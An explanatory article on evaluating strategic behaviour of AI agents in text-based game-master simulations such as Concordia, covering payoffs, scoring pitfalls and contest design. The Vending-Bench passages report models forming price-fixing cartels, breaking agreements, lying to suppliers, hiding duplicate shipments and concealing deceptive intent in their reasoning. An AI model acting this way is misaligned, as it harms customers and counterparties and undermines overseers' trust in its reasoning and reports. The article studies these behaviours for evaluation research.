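# Evaluating strategic behaviour in multi-agent AI systems with a simulated game master

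## What a simulated game master does

A simulated game master is a program that runs a text-based world in which AI agents act. Each agent describes in ordinary sentences what it tries to do. The game master decides what happens and tells each agent what that agent observes. In most versions, a language model (an AI system that produces text by predicting how a passage continues) does some or all of this work. Researchers use this setup to study behaviour that appears only among several agents, such as cooperation, bargaining and deception. Much of that behaviour consists of conversation, and conventional computer games with a fixed menu of moves allow little conversation.

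A player agent is an AI agent that acts inside the simulated world. The focal agent is the player agent being evaluated, and its co-players are the other player agents, which the evaluator usually chooses or writes. An episode is one run of a scenario, from the opening scene to the final score.

### From the tabletop to Concordia

The term "game master" and the idea behind it come from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. A handful of people each play one character, and another person, the Dungeon Master, runs the rest of the world. According to D&D Beyond's introduction for beginners, *What Is Dungeons & Dragons*, the players say what their characters do and the Dungeon Master works out what happens as a result, sometimes after a roll of the dice. For example, a player can say that her character tries to pick a lock, but the Dungeon Master determines whether the door opens.

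Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, applied this division of labour to language models. Their open-source software library, Concordia, comes mainly from Google DeepMind. A player agent in Concordia produces an attempted action such as "Alex makes breakfast", and the game master answers with an event statement, a sentence that establishes what happened as a result. The game master has to keep the state of the world consistent, tell agents what they can observe, decide how their actions affect the world and each other, and resolve conflicts between attempted actions.

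Concordia's designers attach most importance to what they call grounding. A tabletop group tracks health points with pencil and paper, and a character whose points run out dies, regardless of the story. Concordia's equivalent is the grounded variable, a quantity such as money or votes that the game master tracks explicitly and checks for validity. If an agent with 10 coins tries to pay 12, the game master can refuse the payment and tell the agent the action was invalid.

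### One turn, step by step

Take an invented market scene. Ana has 10 coins and wants a crate of fish that Ben is selling. Both are player agents. In the order of operations that Vezhnevets and colleagues set out in 2023, Ana's turn runs roughly like this:

1. The game master brings its description of the world up to date and sends Ana an observation, the part of that description she is entitled to see. She is at Ben's stall, she has 10 coins, and Ben has one crate left.
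2. Ana's agent replies with an attempted action in free text. Ana offers 6 coins and remarks that a stall across the square asks only 5. No such stall exists.
3. The game master resolves the attempt. It collects what it holds about the world into one prompt, adds Ana's attempt, and has the language model reason in writing about what happens.
4. Out of this comes an event statement: "Ana haggled with Ben and bought the crate for 6 coins." It goes into the game master's memory, and from then on that is what happened.
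5. The parts of the game master that keep grounded variables adjust them to the event statement. Ana's purse goes down to 4 coins and Ben's goes up by 6.
6. The game master works out who noticed the event and sends them new observations. Ben learns that he has sold his crate. Unless something in the scenario ends the episode here, the next player's turn begins.

In step 4, the game master made two decisions of its own. It left out Ana's lie about the other stall, so anyone who searches the event statements for deception will find none. It also had Ben accept the sale, though Ben's agent never agreed to it. This can easily happen in practice. One of the sample event statements in the 2023 paper reads "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond", though Bob's agent had supplied only the call.

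Ana's exact words may still be stored in a log. The record of events is everything the environment stores about an episode: event statements, grounded variables and logs. A scorer, which can be a rule, a program or another language model, then turns that record into numbers. If the scorer reads only the event statements, the lie in the log does not affect the result.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also write the resolution step as a formula:

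*e* ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*), *a* )

Here *a* is the attempted action, *z* is the current state of the game master's components, *f* is the procedure that turns that state into a prompt, *p* is the language model and *e* is the event statement. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The same attempt in the same situation can therefore end differently in two runs, as it could with dice, but nobody has specified the odds of each outcome.

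### Code and language model in one game master

The game master consists of components, modules that each handle one aspect of the world, such as who is where or who owns what. In version 2 of the library, described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), the game master and the players are the same kind of object, called an "entity". An entity is a named container whose behaviour depends entirely on the components inside it. Several "context" components contribute information, and exactly one "acting" component combines it into a decision.

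Components mix ordinary Python code with calls to a language model. In the market scene, a few lines of code could subtract the 6 coins, while a language-model call decides whether Ben takes offence at the offer. A designer can let the model make up nearly everything, hold it to hard-coded rules, or choose anything in between. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to leave to the model and what to fix in code.

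Another part of the software controls when agents act. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025) lists among the changes an "engine" that structures the exchange between agents and game master. Agents can act in turn, all at once, or independently at any time. Timing matters for strategy because choosing before you know the other side's choice is a different problem from choosing afterwards. The 2023 version offered a "quasi-simultaneous" mode in which players still acted in a set order within each time step. An evaluator who wants blind choices has to make sure that the second player can't observe the first player's move before acting.

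"Concordia's game master" refers to a family of programs, so two studies can both use Concordia and share very little of what decides their outcomes. When the United Nations University released a tool for building Concordia simulations without writing code, it sensibly included the exact library version behind the accompanying paper's results, with two small changes to the game master (*The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*, 2026).

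### Why a good story can spoil a fair test

Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three purposes for such a program, adapting a classification from Ron Edwards's 2004 essay on tabletop games, *System Does Matter*. An evaluationist wants to find out which AI systems do better at something, and needs balanced starting conditions, a consistent procedure and clear measures of success. A dramatist wants a compelling story. A simulationist wants a small simulated world that behaves like the real one, for research or forecasting.

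The library can serve all of them, but in their view a single scenario cannot serve them equally well. In their own example, a dramatist's game master resolves actions flexibly to make a satisfying narrative, and physical consistency may suffer. Storytelling conflicts with testing at least as sharply. Suppose an agent breaks its promises round after round, and the scenario's rules reward that. If the game master follows the conventions of a good story, in which cheats get caught, it produces a witness and the scheme collapses. The final score then looks like evidence that the agent was bad at deception or that deception goes unrewarded, although nothing the agent did caused the scheme to fail. A fair test needs the same attempt in the same circumstances to have the same chances of success, even if the result is dull.

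Realism can also interfere with evaluation. For example, a storm that sinks one merchant's boat is realistic but adds noise to a comparison of merchants.

Human game masters routinely face this tension. The official rules, in D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, make the Dungeon Master both a referee and an improviser who imagines consequences "in a way that will make the game fun for everyone". Combining the roles does little harm in an ordinary game, where the players' performance isn't being formally compared. A language model has presumably been trained on far more fiction than refereeing, so an evaluator should check whether it favours the story or the rules before relying on its rulings.

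### Payoffs, mixed motives and repeated play

Whether a ruling was fair depends on what each choice was supposed to be worth. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. It represents that worth as a payoff, which is a number given to each player for each combination of choices.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) uses "mixed-motive" for interactions in which agents have overlapping but not identical goals. Ana and Ben's interaction is mixed-motive because both gain from a sale at any price between the least he would accept and the most she would pay, but they disagree about where in that range the price should fall. Chess is not mixed-motive, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

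The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual numbers, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other player does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

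When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player facing a constant defector loses the first round and defects from then on, earning 9 points to its opponent's 14.

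Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how much the future matters. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability *w*. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average. Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is less once *w* exceeds 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²), which is less only once *w* exceeds 2/3. So with these payoffs, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation when *w* is at least 2/3. If the players know which round is the last, for example because the evaluator mentioned the number of rounds in the opening scene, the standard argument for defection applies again. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

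Language models add a complication that the textbook does not cover. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that asking a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a valid test, because models have been trained on countless papers about it. They add that many researchers think the experiment can work if a different story hides the same incentives. The bare game gives a player only two options, but when the story is set in a fishing village and a player "sends most of the nets it promised, a day late", the game master has to decide whether that counts as cooperation.

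A single error by the game master can affect the rest of a game. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet for ten rounds, and the game master misreads the first player's cooperation as defection in round four. The second player retaliates in round five, the first retaliates in round six, and they continue to alternate defections until the end. The totals are 29 and 24 instead of 30 and 30. Because the defections from round five onwards are real, a careful reader of the record would see two agents in conflict and would have to check the original wording of round four to find out why.

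The 2023 paper counts not having to specify payoffs in advance as an advantage of this style of modelling. That may well be right for exploring a social process that nobody fully understands. For evaluation, I would call it a disadvantage, because without known payoffs we can't tell whether 24 points reflects poor play or a poor ruling.

### What goes into a final score

Smith and colleagues, who report on a contest that used Concordia at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, define an environment in a way that helps separate the parts of a score. They describe it as a game without rewards, *E* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *A*, *p*⟩, where *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *O* the players' observations and *A* their actions. The rule *p* (not the language model *p* in the earlier formula) takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the probabilities of the next state and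 the next observations. The game master supplies this rule in a simulation like Concordia, as the rulebook does in chess. The definition leaves out rewards, so a scorer has to add them.

The final score therefore depends on the player agents, the game master and the scorer, but the evaluator set out to measure only the player agents, including the focal agent.

Some evidence suggests that the game master can have a large effect on results. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, used Concordia to simulate small economies under different systems of government. Agents seemed to build the most houses under the most collectivist system when the game master was set to favour equality, and under the most libertarian system when it was set to favour productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation,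 so the study is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate of the effect.

A game master can also distort outcomes without favouring anything, by doing its job badly. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 short Concordia simulations with GPT-4o-mini and had the same model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the effects it had generated fitted the scene and the characters' beliefs. The highest average rating was 2.11. In one case, a character's belief was present in the model's reasoning but disappeared when the game master condensed the action into an event statement, as Ana's lie did. The ratings are weak evidence about current systems, because the model was a small one from 2024, it graded its own work, and only two people checked the grades. But any game master that condenses actions into event statements risks losing information in this way. Liu, Hui and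 colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe a related fault in environments run by language models. They call it "silent state drift", and it occurs when the simulated world departs from what the agents' actions should have produced and no error appears.

Technical failures can look like strategy. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives an example from a game in which hidden werewolves face a village. If the call to the language model fails on the witch's turn, the software may skip her turn, and the village loses a chance to save or poison someone. If the call fails for one werewolf, the others can still name a victim. An overloaded server would therefore make the werewolves look cleverer. The paper could report that its experiments had no such failures only because failed calls were logged.

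It is also not always clear what does the scoring. In one place, Smith and colleagues have the game master compute the scores, but in their appendix a separate reward model, itself based on a language model, scores the outcomes the game master generated. If a score looks wrong, the game master may have misstated what happened, or the scorer may have misjudged a correct ruling. Both errors can produce the same score, but they need different repairs.

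An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by running every agent with the same game master and the same scorer and reporting only how the agents compare. This largely cancels errors that affect all agents equally, but not errors that depend on how an agent writes. For example, if the model behind the game master tends to let actions succeed when they are described at length and with confidence, an agent that writes this way will rank higher without understanding its co-players any better.

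## Deciding what counts as strategic behaviour and how to measure it

In the market scene, Ana lied to get the crate for 6 coins. An evaluator could measure the price she got, whether she lied, or whether she would have told the same lie to a seller who could see across the square that there was no other stall. Each of these needs different data, so the evaluator has to choose among them before writing the scenario.

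### Outcomes, conduct and dependence on others

The price is an outcome, a fact about who gained what. Outcomes are the easiest to measure because grounded variables usually record them, but they reveal little about strategy. For example, Ana would also have paid 6 coins if Ben had accepted her first offer because he wanted to go home early.

Lying is a form of conduct, as are keeping or breaking promises, making secret agreements, and sanctioning, which means penalising another agent for something it did. Measuring conduct takes more work because someone has to define what counts as an instance and then find the instances in the record of events, assuming the game master recorded them.

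Strategic behaviour is action that depends on what the agent expects others to know, believe or do in response. Whether Ana would lie to the better-placed seller matters because it shows whether her conduct changes with the person in front of her. An agent that tells every seller about the imaginary stall, including sellers who can see the empty square, is dishonest but hardly strategic. One episode can't show this difference, so the evaluator needs at least two that differ only in the other agent.

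A single label can cover several of these targets. For example, the 2024 Concordia contest aimed to measure cooperative intelligence, which combines an agent's own success with the welfare of the group. Such a broad score can rise for several reasons, so it helps to record its parts separately.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to measure what an agent can do or what it tends to do. To test whether an agent can bluff, the evaluator can tell it to win by any means, give it many attempts and look at the best one. To measure its tendency to bluff, the evaluator should use the instructions the agent would get in ordinary use and count the episodes in which it bluffs. An agent that bluffs in 2 out of 50 episodes is clearly able to bluff, but its bluffing rate is only 4%, and that rate depends on the prompt.

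A count of zero is more ambiguous, because the agent may have decided against lying, never thought of it, or had nothing to gain by it in that scenario. An evaluator can check the scenario by adding a scripted player that lies and seeing whether it earns more. The evaluator can then run the focal agent again with an explicit instruction to deceive, to see whether it had the ability.

### Three policies over ten rounds

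The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is enough to show how much depends on the choice of partners. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Take three of them, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and constant defection, and let each play ten rounds against each. The row player earns:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a tit-for-tat player | Against a constant defector |
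|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 50 | 14 | 10 |

If the evaluator pairs agents only with cooperators and tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player will both earn 30 every time. They will also make the same move in every round, so the evaluator can't tell them apart even from a complete transcript. Against a defector, however, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing, while the tit-for-tat player earns 9.

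The same choice of partners also ranks constant defection first, which is the wrong result if the evaluator was looking for cooperation. With partners split evenly between cooperators and tit-for-tat players, constant defection averages (50 + 14)/2 = 32 points, while unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat each average 30. Constant defection still leads after an equal share of defectors is added, with an average of 24.7 against 23 for tit-for-tat and 20 for unconditional cooperation.

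If *c*, *t* and *d* are the shares of cooperators, tit-for-tat players and defectors among the partners, tit-for-tat beats constant defection only when 16*t* > 20*c* + *d*. If there are no defectors, cooperators must make up less than four ninths of the partners for tit-for-tat to win. An evaluator who fills a test with trusting co-players will therefore mostly learn which agents exploit trust.

### What each measure leaves out

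Own return is the focal agent's average payoff. It is the natural first number to report, but it leaves out how the agent earned the points, and it depends heavily on the other agents, as the 32 against 30 shows.

Joint welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, so it doesn't show how those payoffs are distributed. When an unconditional cooperator meets a defector, the pair earns 50 points, all of which go to the defector. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the pair earns only 23, so an agent gets a higher joint welfare score by letting a defector exploit it than by retaliating.

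The gap to the best response is the most that any agent could have earned against a given partner, minus what the evaluated agent earned. The maximum against an unconditional cooperator is 50, earned by defecting in every round. The maximum against a constant defector is 10. Against a tit-for-tat player it is 32, earned by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the partner can no longer retaliate. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 30, 9 and 30 against these three partners, so its gaps are 20, 1 and 2.

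This measure doesn't reflect decency, since closing the gap against a cooperator means exploiting it fully. The best response may also depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have. Suppose an agent knows only that its partner is equally likely to be a cooperator or a tit-for-tat player. It can test the partner by defecting in round one and cooperating in round two. If the partner doesn't retaliate in round two, the agent defects from then on and ends with 48 points. If the partner does retaliate, the agent cooperates until a last-round defection and ends with 31. The average of 39.5 is well above the 32 from constant defection, but below the 41 available to an agent that knew its partner from the start. In a text world, where an agent can attempt anything it can describe, nobody can work out the true best response, so the evaluator has to use the best result that any tested agent achieved.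 This can make the gap look smaller than it is.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent who knows the agent's policy can gain from playing against it. Such an opponent scores 50 points against an unconditional cooperator, 32 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against a constant defector. The defector is therefore the hardest of the three to exploit, although two defectors score poorly against each other. In practice, an evaluator has to search for an opponent that can exploit the agent, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. An agent that no scripted player could cheat might still give its coins to a co-player who appeals to its sympathy.

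The rate of broken promises is the number of promises an agent broke divided by the number that have fallen due. The rate is undefined for an agent that never promises anything, and very low for one that promises only what it was going to do anyway. The evaluator also needs a rule for how to count a promise that an agent breaks after the other side has broken its own.

The last measure is the change in action when only the partner changes. Tit-for-tat cooperates in 100% of rounds with a cooperator and in 10% with a defector, a drop of 90 percentage points. The drop is zero for the two unconditional policies. This measure comes closest to the definition of strategic behaviour, but it can't separate anticipation from reaction, since tit-for-tat only copies the last move it saw. To detect expectations, an evaluator has to keep the history the same and change what the partner knows or can still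 do, for example by telling the agent that its partner won't see the next move. When swapping partners, the evaluator also has to take care to keep everything else the same, because a new partner usually has a different name and writing style, and the game master may respond to either.

Averaged over the three partners, the policies come out like this:

| | Unconditional cooperation | Tit-for-tat | Constant defection |
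|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 20 | 23 | 24.7 |
| Joint welfare | 56.7 | 47.7 | 31 |
| Gap to the best response (smaller is better) | 10.7 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Most an opponent can earn against it | 50 | 32 | 10 |
| Drop in cooperation when a defector replaces a cooperator | 0 points | 90 points | 0 points |

Constant defection does best on three rows, unconditional cooperation on joint welfare, and tit-for-tat on the last row, so choosing only one of these measures to report also means choosing which kind of agent to prefer.

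### When cooperation is the harm

So far only the two players have mattered, but in a market other people matter too. Suppose Ben and a second fishmonger, Carla, buy crates at 4 coins each. While they compete, each sells 10 crates at 5 coins and makes a profit of 10 coins. If they agree to charge 7 coins, each sells only 8 crates but makes a profit of 24 coins.

If Ben and Carla are the only player agents, joint welfare has risen from 20 to 48, and the episode looks like successful cooperation. That total leaves out the customers, who may exist only as a line of code in the game master. They now pay 32 coins more for 16 crates and go without the other four, so they lose more than the 28 coins the sellers gained.

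Ben and Carla have formed a cartel, a group of sellers who agree on prices instead of competing. This is collusion, in which agents cooperate successfully at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. Two other kinds of failure produce quite different numbers. In miscoordination, agents want compatible things but fail to fit their actions together, as when Ben and Carla each hope to have the market to themselves for a day and both pick Tuesday. In conflict, agents' interests clash and they end up worse off than under a deal they could have made, as when two agents who always defect get 10 points each.

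Miscoordination and conflict can produce the same low joint score, but letting the agents talk beforehand helps an evaluator distinguish the two. Talking should remove most of the problem if the agents merely failed to coordinate, since they then have every reason to be truthful about their plans and to believe each other, but it may help much less if they are in conflict, since they may lie. Collusion raises the player agents' joint score while harming outsiders, so an evaluator will see the harm only after giving those outsiders a payoff and counting it.

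The conduct measures need the same care. Retaliation sustains cooperation between tit-for-tat players, but it also sustains cartels, because a seller who expects a price war is less likely to undercut the others. A count of broken promises would include a seller breaking a promise to fix prices, even though customers benefit.

### Money and misconduct in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, reports money and conduct separately. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can trade and work together, but each gets its own score.

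According to notes on a conference talk by the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), the team focused on how much agents earned until runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shifted its attention to how they earned it. Models aren't instructed to misbehave, but in the single-player version they are told that they will be judged "solely" on their final balance. The results therefore describe what models tend to do under that kind of pressure. A prompt that also mentioned the law or the company's reputation might well produce different conduct.

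In one Arena round, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the business news outlet Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, against a wholesale cost of $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and lowered its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that its rival be fined or disqualified.

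The number of broken promises here depends on what counts as a breach. If any price under the agreed minimum is a breach, there were two. If a promise lapses once the other side has broken it, there was one, and the complaint to management was unjustified. Over the whole round, the same outlet reports eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, but doesn't say how many agreements each model made. Opus 5 looks much the worst on these counts and may have been, but an agent that broke eleven of forty agreements would be more reliable than one that broke two of three.

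The next round followed in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances over four Arena games of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7. The balances don't show how the models behaved. None of the three colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

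Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Those rejections are much more informative than a count of zero cartels alone, because they show that the model saw the opportunity and turned it down. The comparison between the two models is still imperfect, because they faced different rivals and a cartel needs willing partners.

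In the single-player version, Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 and Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels can't explain this difference, because a single player has no competitors to fix prices with. The $1,947 gap is also smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs attaches to Opus 5's average.

A high balance also doesn't require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-player average, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, earned less than its predecessors but joined fewer cartels, so a table of balances alone would make it look simply worse.

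These are small samples from a company's own benchmark. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the researchers considered the results too limited for firm comparisons of the models' reliability. The benchmark is useful to evaluators mainly for how it reports results, with one column for the balance and others for what the agent did to get it.

### Whether the right rule lies behind the behaviour

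A count of cartels or attacks still doesn't show what the agent was responding to. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, addressed this by changing one feature of a game at a time. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The agents rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection. The program stops the game after ten periods, but in the basic version the agents know only that the length is unknown.

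GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version:

| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

The version with a known ending provides good evidence of dependence. Only the agents' information changed, while the payoffs, the number of agents and the real length stayed the same, so their conduct must have responded to what they now expected. What they had learned from game theory textbooks may explain part of this response, and Chupilkin accepts that training data shapes the models' behaviour. But the agents didn't fully follow the standard textbook argument, under which they would attack at once. On average,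 war came after 1.7 peaceful periods.

The result for three agents is weaker than it looks, because adding a player can make war more likely even if no agent behaves differently. Suppose each agent keeps the peace with a fixed probability *s*, however many players there are. Two agents kept the peace in 35% of games, so *s*² = 0.35 and *s* is about 0.59. Three such agents would keep it in *s*³, or about 21%, of games. War would then break out in 79% of games, close to the observed 81.3%. This rough calculation lumps together four models that differ greatly in aggression, and handling them separately would lower the 79%. Chupilkin also found that the agents' reasoning shifted towards vulnerability and striking first, so their behaviour may have changed. It would be better to compare the share of agents that attack, because that measures conduct rather than the outcome of the game.

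Measuring only how often an agent makes each choice can also mislead. An agent that cooperates in half of all rounds may be choosing at random, or it may be copying a partner who cooperates half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, studied this problem with rock-paper-scissors. Some of their simulated players chose each move at random with fixed probabilities, while others followed a rule such as copying the opponent's last move. Language models read between 100 and 1,000 rounds of play and had to identify the two players from a list. In a second experiment, the models also had to continue the game for 1,000 rounds as those players would.

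Models often got the overall frequencies of moves right even when they identified the wrong strategy. In 41.8% of the 282 wrong answers that Wang and colleagues examined, the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors were within 0.02 of the true ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An evaluator who compared only the frequencies would have accepted all of these answers.

Models that recognised a rule didn't always follow it. Wang and colleagues gave models the true history and asked only for the next move. When the models had identified the player correctly, DeepSeek Chat chose the right move 66.7% of the time, GPT-5 89.5% and DeepSeek Reasoner 97.2%. DeepSeek Reasoner, the strongest model tested, still recognised players well when their rules depended on the last two rounds instead of one, but it followed those rules less consistently.

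The study had models recognise and continue rules without trying to win anything, so it can't show whether a model that bargains well does so for the right reasons. Its results do suggest that an evaluator who needs a tit-for-tat co-player should write it in code, because a language model told to play tit-for-tat may cooperate about as often as it should but at the wrong moments. They also suggest that it is safer to calculate an agent's rule from the log than to ask a language model to identify it. Longer histories didn't help the models identify players and often made them worse, whereas maximum likelihood, an ordinary statistical method that picks the player most likely to have produced the data, identified every player from the same histories.

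For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the evaluator can simply calculate how often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. These percentages are 100% and 0% for tit-for-tat, and both are 100% for unconditional cooperation. If no partner ever defects, the second percentage is undefined and the evaluator can't tell the two policies apart.

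### What stated reasoning can prove about intent

Language-model agents can also write down their reasons, which seems to be a more direct way to find the rule behind an action. Chupilkin required each agent to return an action, a message and its private reasoning. The other agent never saw the reasoning, and saw the messages only in the version with communication. In the basic game, some agents argued for striking first as a precaution and others for trying to sustain cooperation. When they knew the number of periods, they explicitly reasoned backwards from the last one. In their messages, agents proposed informal rules and appealed to their record of cooperation, and a few announced that they would strike first.

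An evaluator who has both the public and private texts can look for contradictions. A public pledge of restraint alongside a private plan to attack, followed by an attack, is about the strongest textual evidence of deception. The plan alone is weaker evidence. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship" when it considered becoming a competitor's supplier. This shows that the model formulated the idea, but an evaluator would need to find the offer it made to the competitor to count it as conduct.

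It is harder to show that the reasoning caused the action. A model, like a person, can produce a plausible justification for a choice it made on other grounds. Chupilkin's format lists the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that fills in the fields in that order writes its reasoning after it has chosen the action. The reasoning may have more influence on actions in later periods, because the program shows each agent its own earlier reasoning.

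Andon Labs avoids part of this difficulty with a strict rule about lies. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it) when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, with the true price still in its context window, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

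The rule works even when the model never admits in its reasoning that it is deceiving anyone. In another run, Opus 5.5 wrote that it was dividing its agreed prices by about 1.2 to get a benchmark and setting "counter prices" at about 0.95 of that, which reads like routine preparation for a negotiation. In its email, it then presented the results, roughly 0.79 times the prices it had actually paid, as what its previous distributor had charged. A scorer that searched the reasoning for words like "lie" or "pretend" would have found nothing. The reasoning shows only how the model calculated the numbers, and the deception becomes clear when it is compared with the email and the real prices.

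For the same reason, innocent-sounding reasoning can't prove that an agent is innocent. A model may leave its motive out, and may learn to do so if developers penalise it for stating bad ones. An evaluator can instead change the motive and see whether the conduct changes. To test whether an agent lied to get a discount, the evaluator can restart the episode many times from just before the lie, with the supplier's price now fixed and the agent aware of it. If the agent gives the false quote as often as before, the hope of a discount didn't produce it, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning.

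## Choosing scenarios, co-players and a ranking rule: the 2024 Concordia Contest

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection came first because enough of its partners were trusting. The organisers of the 2024 Concordia Contest faced the same problem with real agents, and had to choose scenarios and co-players that would reward cooperation, then a rule for ranking the entrants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered an agent for the final evaluation.

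*Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, defines cooperative intelligence as an ability that must work in many settings and with many kinds of partner. Most of the contest's design follows from that requirement. An agent that has learned to handle one seller in one market may fail in a wage dispute, so the organisers needed many settings, many partners and a way to combine the results.

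### The world and the population in it

Every contest scenario has two parts. The substrate is the rules of the world, including what players can do and observe. The population is the group of agents in it. An evaluator who keeps the parts separate can put new sellers in the same market, or move the same kinds of co-player to a different world. If an agent's score then drops, the evaluator knows which change caused it.

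This split comes from Melting Pot, an earlier DeepMind test suite for agents that learn by trial and error. It tests how well agents in small two-dimensional worlds do with co-players they never met in training. Melting Pot had its own NeurIPS contest in 2023, and the Concordia organisers kept its structure but had agents interact in language. Concordia's game master also does part of what ordinary code does in Melting Pot, which is to decide what effect each move has and what it earns.

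Smith and colleagues write a scenario as *G* = ⟨*E*, *ρ*, *m*⟩, where *E* is the substrate (a game without rewards), *ρ* is the strategy of the background players and *m* is the mode. If the focal agent follows strategy *π*, its score is *s*(*G*, *π*). Because *E* contains no payoffs, an evaluator can score profit in a market and then score honesty in the same market. However, the definition also allows scoring rules that are a poor match for the substrate.

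The mode is either "resident" or "visitor". In resident mode, most players are copies of the focal agent and a minority follow *ρ*. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority. The distinction comes from evolutionary game theory, where researchers study whether a few newcomers with a different strategy can outperform an established population.

A small calculation shows what the two modes add. Suppose that five players meet in pairs for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A focal player's average per ten-round match is:

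| Focal policy | Resident, with one defector present | Visitor among four tit-for-tat players | Visitor among four unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 22.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 24.75 | 30 | 30 |
| Constant defection | 10 | 14 | 50 |

The resident scenario shows whether cooperation survives the arrival of a defector. Among unconditional cooperators, the lone defector averages 50 points to the residents' 22.5, so defection would spread. But among tit-for-tat players, it averages 14 to their 24.75. The first visitor scenario shows whether a newcomer can fit in with an existing custom. Over these two scenarios, tit-for-tat averages 27.4 points, unconditional cooperation 26.3 and constant defection 12, so the defector now comes last. Adding the third scenario would roughly double the defector's average to 24.7, but it would still come last.

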